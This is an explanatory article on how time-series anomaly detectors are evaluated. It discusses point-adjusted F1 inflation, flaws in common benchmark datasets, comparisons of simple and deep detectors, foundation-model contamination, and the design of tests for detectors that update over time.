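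In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022), Kim, Choi and colleagues compared seven published neural-network detectors with random scores on five popular datasets. They also tested a baseline with no model, which uses the size of the raw readings as the surprise score. The table shows F1 scores, with the best of the seven detectors for each dataset.

| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best detector, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Best detector, unadjusted | Raw readings, unadjusted |
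|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 | 0.781 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 | 0.353 |
| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 | 0.239 |
| SMAP (satellite) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 | 0.229 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 | 0.494 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat every detector on four of the five datasets. The exception, SMD, has short anomalous stretches, averaging 90 points. Without adjustment, random scores do no better than flagging every point. On MSL, where 10.5 per cent of the points are anomalous, flagging every point would give an F1 score of 0.190, and the best neural network reached only 0.217.

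Most of the published detectors did worse than the raw-readings baseline. Kim and colleagues write that one detector, GDN, consistently beat their baselines, but their table contradicts this for MSL.

One proposed rule credits a detector with the whole anomalous stretch only if it flags more than K per cent of it. With K at 20, random flags on 2 per cent of points would almost never qualify. The stricter rule can reverse a ranking. *Unraveling the "Anomaly" in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) compared a trained autoencoder with an untrained copy on the KPI dataset. The trained network scored higher with ordinary point adjustment (0.524 to 0.463) but lower under the stricter rule (0.279 to 0.294).

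Point adjustment also ignores detection delay, as *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) points out. An alarm in the last minute of a failure gets the same credit as one in the first. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a version that gives credit only for an alarm within the first k points. When k is 10, the random program's chance of a hit falls from 87 to 18 per cent. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) also offers a delay limit, as well as a rule that counts each stretch as one event whatever its length. Under that rule, the random program has about four hits and 190 false alarms, so its precision is about 2 per cent.

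### Flaws in the test data

A fair scoring rule doesn't help if the data are unsuitable. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the popular collections from Yahoo, Numenta and NASA, along with a server dataset, and argued that they have four flaws.

Wu and Keogh claim that many of the anomalies are trivial to detect. On 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, or 86 per cent, they could separate the anomalies from the normal data with one line of code, which typically flags jumps larger than some limit. The figure was 66 per cent for the series from Yahoo's real traffic. But they used the labels to choose the best settings for each series, so the result doesn't show that one simple detector would work on 86 per cent of the series without the labels.

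The density of anomalies is also unrealistic. In three of the NASA series, a single anomalous region makes up more than half the test data. Wu and Keogh describe a weakening pump that causes an anomaly on each of ten nights. A detector that finds only the first anomaly has the same recall as one that finds only the last, but it saves ten batches of product instead of one.

Some labels are wrong or arbitrary. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving, Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that equally deserved a label, such as Independence Day, Labor Day and a street protest. A detector that flagged those seven would be scored as raising false alarms. Wu and Keogh also attribute the anomaly labelled as the New York marathon to the clock change on the same day.

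Their last criticism is that anomalies cluster near the end of recordings, especially in Yahoo's data, because many machines run until they fail. A program that flags only the last point therefore has a good chance of being right.

Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning these collections and released the UCR Anomaly Archive, which has 250 series with one anomaly each. In one series, they replaced a single right-foot step in a walking record with a step from the person's weaker left foot. The detector only has to output the most likely location, so its score is the share of series it gets right. This makes results easy to compare, but it doesn't test false alarms, which Wu and Keogh say researchers should measure separately.

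In their 2024 paper *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos accept much of the criticism but object to the replacement. Real series often have several anomalies, and they argue that some UCR series contain unlabeled suspicious stretches. They also consider trivial anomalies useful because sophisticated detectors sometimes miss them. That is a good reason to keep some easy cases, but a high score on a collection of mostly easy cases is still little evidence that a detector is good.

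### Simple methods against deep ones

Liu and Paparrizos built TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 series drawn from 40 datasets, and tested 40 detectors on it. They tuned each detector on data that was not used for testing. Their preferred measure, VUS-PR, averages precision over all levels of recall and over several tolerances for alarms slightly before or after the labelled anomaly. The table shows some results for single-channel series.

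| Detector | Type | VUS-PR | F1 by event | F1, point-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-PCA | Statistical | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| KShapeAD | Statistical | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | Foundation model | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| CNN | Neural network | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| SR | Statistical | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| TimesFM | Foundation model | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Anomaly Transformer | Neural network | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

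Sub-PCA, which scored highest on VUS-PR, applies principal component analysis to short stretches of the series. Liu and Paparrizos conclude that simple methods often do better than advanced neural networks. For series with several channels, principal component analysis, a plain convolutional network (CNN) and two other neural networks all scored 0.31, so neither simple methods nor neural networks came out ahead.

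The conclusion depends partly on the measure. When each anomalous stretch counts as one event, the CNN and the forecasting model TimesFM do much better than Sub-PCA, and this measure doesn't inflate the results of random scores the way point adjustment does. An operator who needs one alarm per fault might reasonably prefer the CNN. But SR, a statistical method that needs little computation, did slightly better still, so the result doesn't show that such an operator needs a neural network.

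Each detector's scores also vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Sub-PCA scored 0.93 on logs from a computing cluster and 0.03 on simulated engine data, while KShapeAD scored 0.33 and 0.89 on the same two datasets. On Yahoo's data, TimesFM beat Sub-PCA 0.81 to 0.14. An operator should therefore test a few detectors on data similar to their own before choosing one.

When choosing series from multichannel recordings for their benchmark, Liu and Paparrizos ran several detectors and kept only the series on which the best detector did well. This removes bad labels, but it can also remove real anomalies that no current method can find, so the benchmark may underestimate how much the detectors miss.

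*RankShift* (Ahmed, 2026), from Microsoft, compared a classical statistical formula with an autoencoder on three sets of computer logs and found mixed results. The formula's AUROC was 0.999 against the autoencoder's 1.000 on the first set, 0.699 against 0.864 on the second, and 0.983 against 0.949 on the third. *Position* (2024), a critique of the field, calls for testing complex methods against simpler baselines, as such comparisons do. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* says it is still unclear which methods perform best, largely because of flawed evaluation.

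### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model learns from a large collection of series before it is used on the operator's data. Some, such as TimesFM and Chronos, forecast the next value, and their forecast error can serve as a surprise score. In TSB-AD, TimesFM ranked first and Chronos third on series with point anomalies. Both did worse on long anomalous stretches, which Liu and Paparrizos attribute mostly to forecasting one value at a time from a limited window. Once a fault fills that window, the model may predict that the fault will continue.

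MOMENT, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of series, did better overall. Even without fine-tuning, it scored 0.38, only 0.04 below Sub-PCA. But its training data included anomaly-detection datasets, which may have contained some of the test series. Liu and Paparrizos checked for this overlap using a subset that MOMENT's developers had held back from training.

| Detector | Full benchmark | Held-back subset |
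|---|---|---|
| KShapeAD | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| MOMENT, without fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.12 |

MOMENT's score fell by about two thirds, while KShapeAD's fell by a fifth. This is a strong reason to distrust MOMENT's result on the full benchmark, although the subset may also contain kinds of anomaly that MOMENT detects poorly. These tests date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about newer foundation models, which need the same check, preferably on data recorded after their training ended.

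### Lucky runs and thresholds chosen in hindsight

In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random scores can still do well under the measures that replaced point adjustment. On each of the 250 UCR series, a random score counted as successful if it reached 90 per cent of the best result from six real detectors. The table shows the share of series on which random scores succeeded.

| Measure | One random run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
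|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Affiliation F1 gives credit for alarms close in time to an anomaly, and VUS-ROC is AUROC with the same tolerances as VUS-PR. Trying many detectors and keeping the best result can inflate both metrics. A randomly wandering anomaly score may happen to be high throughout the one anomalous stretch, which produces a good AUROC. VUS-PR is harder to exploit because precision stays low when anomalies are rare and many normal points also score high.

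Lyu's calculation picks the best run separately for each series. Lyu presents the result as a warning about researchers who run a detector many times and report the best run, but someone who repeats the whole benchmark and reports the best average gains much less, because good and bad luck mostly cancel over 250 series. The results still support reporting every run and using VUS-PR.

Wide tolerances also raise the VUS score that a detector can get by chance. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a correction from research on clustering:

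$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{average random score}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{average random score}}$$

If random scores average 0.60, a detector with 0.76 has an adjusted score of 0.16/0.40, or 0.40.

Many tests also use the labels in the test data to choose the threshold. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) tries every possible threshold on the test data and reports the highest F1. Its stated reason is to compare score quality without the influence of a poor threshold rule. But an operator has to set the threshold before the faults occur, so the reported F1 is the highest this detector could have achieved on those data, and its F1 in use may be far lower.

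### A high AUROC with few detections

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alarms. Suppose a backup job runs in 6 per cent of normal hours, and those hours score higher than every fault, while all other normal hours score lower than every fault. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that limits false alarms to 5 per cent of normal hours is higher than every fault's score, so the detector finds no faults.

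Ahmed's results seem to be a real example. RankShift compares the mix of events in a time window with the mix in normal reference data:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the window's events that fall in category $i$, and $q_i$ is that category's share in the reference data. If one address's share of failed sign-ins rises from 2 to 30 per cent, that address adds $0.28^2/0.02 = 3.92$ to the score, even if the total number of failures stays the same.

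On logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, RankShift had an AUROC of 0.983, but it detected only 21.3 per cent of the anomalous windows when its threshold was set to allow at most 5 per cent false alarms. Ahmed explains that AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, while the detection rate was measured at a single strict one.

That is true in general, but it can't fully explain these figures. The actual false alarm rate was 4.6 per cent, and RankShift missed 78.7 per cent of the anomalies. Each normal window above the threshold therefore scored higher than each missed anomaly. This puts at least

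$$0.046 \times 0.787 = 3.6\%$$

of all pairs in the wrong order, so the AUROC of those scores can be at most about 0.964. With an AUROC of 0.983, RankShift would have had to detect at least 63 per cent of the anomalies at that false alarm rate.

Both figures can be correct because they come from different experiments. Ahmed measured the AUROC on the second half of the log using reference data from the first half, but took the reference data for the detection rate from the second half. By then, some kinds of message common in anomalous windows may have become common in normal windows too, making the anomalies look ordinary compared with the newer reference. This is only a guess, because Ahmed doesn't give the AUROC for the newer reference.

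On logs from another supercomputer, BGL, RankShift's AUROC was 0.923 with a random split, but 0.699 when the reference data came from the first half of the logs and the test data from the second. A random split puts old and new data in both parts, which hides the effect of drift. The observed false alarm rate of 4.6 per cent has a similar limitation. Ahmed divided normal windows from the same period at random into reference, calibration and test data, so the rate doesn't show how many false alarms would follow a later change.

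### Testing a detector that changes

A test of a detector that updates its expectation has to keep the data in time order and set the threshold in advance. The data also need to contain the situations in which updating helps or does damage:

- Lasting harmless changes, such as the phone app that raises night-time traffic, show how long unnecessary alarms continue.
- Slow harmful changes, such as a worsening bearing, show whether the detector learns to treat the damage as normal.
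- Recurring events show what the detector forgets. With the two-week memory from the earlier sensor example, it would have no useful memory of last Christmas by the next one.
- Delayed labels matter for any detector that learns from the correct answers. The test should withhold each label until the operator would really have received it.

The results should list false alarms, detection delay and missed events separately. Suppose one detector finds eight of ten faults with two false alarms, and another finds all ten with five false alarms. Both have an event-level F1 score of 0.8. If the two missed faults are the ones that develop slowly, the first detector may be useless for a machine that wears out gradually.

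The older benchmarks meet few of these requirements. Numenta's scoring rewards early detection, but Wu and Keogh call it exceedingly difficult to interpret and say almost no one uses it. The taxi data cover only seven months, so each annual holiday occurs once and the test can't show whether a detector would recognise it the following year. The UCR archive includes some recurring behaviour. In the walking record, for example, the person slows to turn around several times, with turns in both the training and test data. TSB-AD has a wide range of data, but its measures combine different kinds of error, and none reports detection delay separately. The UCR archive and TSB-AD use labels for tuning or scoring, but neither simulates labels arriving late.

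Some tests come closer to live use. *Merlion* (2021), a software library, retrains the detector as the series progresses and calculates scores in order, as a deployed system would, but for the UCR series it chooses the threshold on the test data. TimeSeriesBench can deny credit to alarms that come after a set delay, but it doesn't measure how late they are. Prati and de Faria's experiments, described earlier, include delayed labels, but they evaluate classifiers rather than anomaly detectors.

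*Revisiting Streaming Anomaly Detection* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) addresses drift most directly. Its generator, SCAR, uses artificial and real data to produce streams with chosen types of anomaly and concept drift. The paper compares nine streaming detectors and four adapted static ones on 76 such streams. A generator can record exactly when each change begins, which makes detection delay easy to measure. How well the results apply in practice still depends on whether the artificial changes resemble those the operator will meet.

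A convincing test also has to be long. A detector that averages one false alarm per 1,000 hours has a 37 per cent chance of raising none in its first 1,000 quiet hours, or about six weeks. Over 3,000 quiet hours, or about four months, that chance falls to 5 per cent. Slow faults are harder to collect, and ten are too few for a precise result. A detector that misses a quarter of such faults on average would still catch all ten about 6 per cent of the time.
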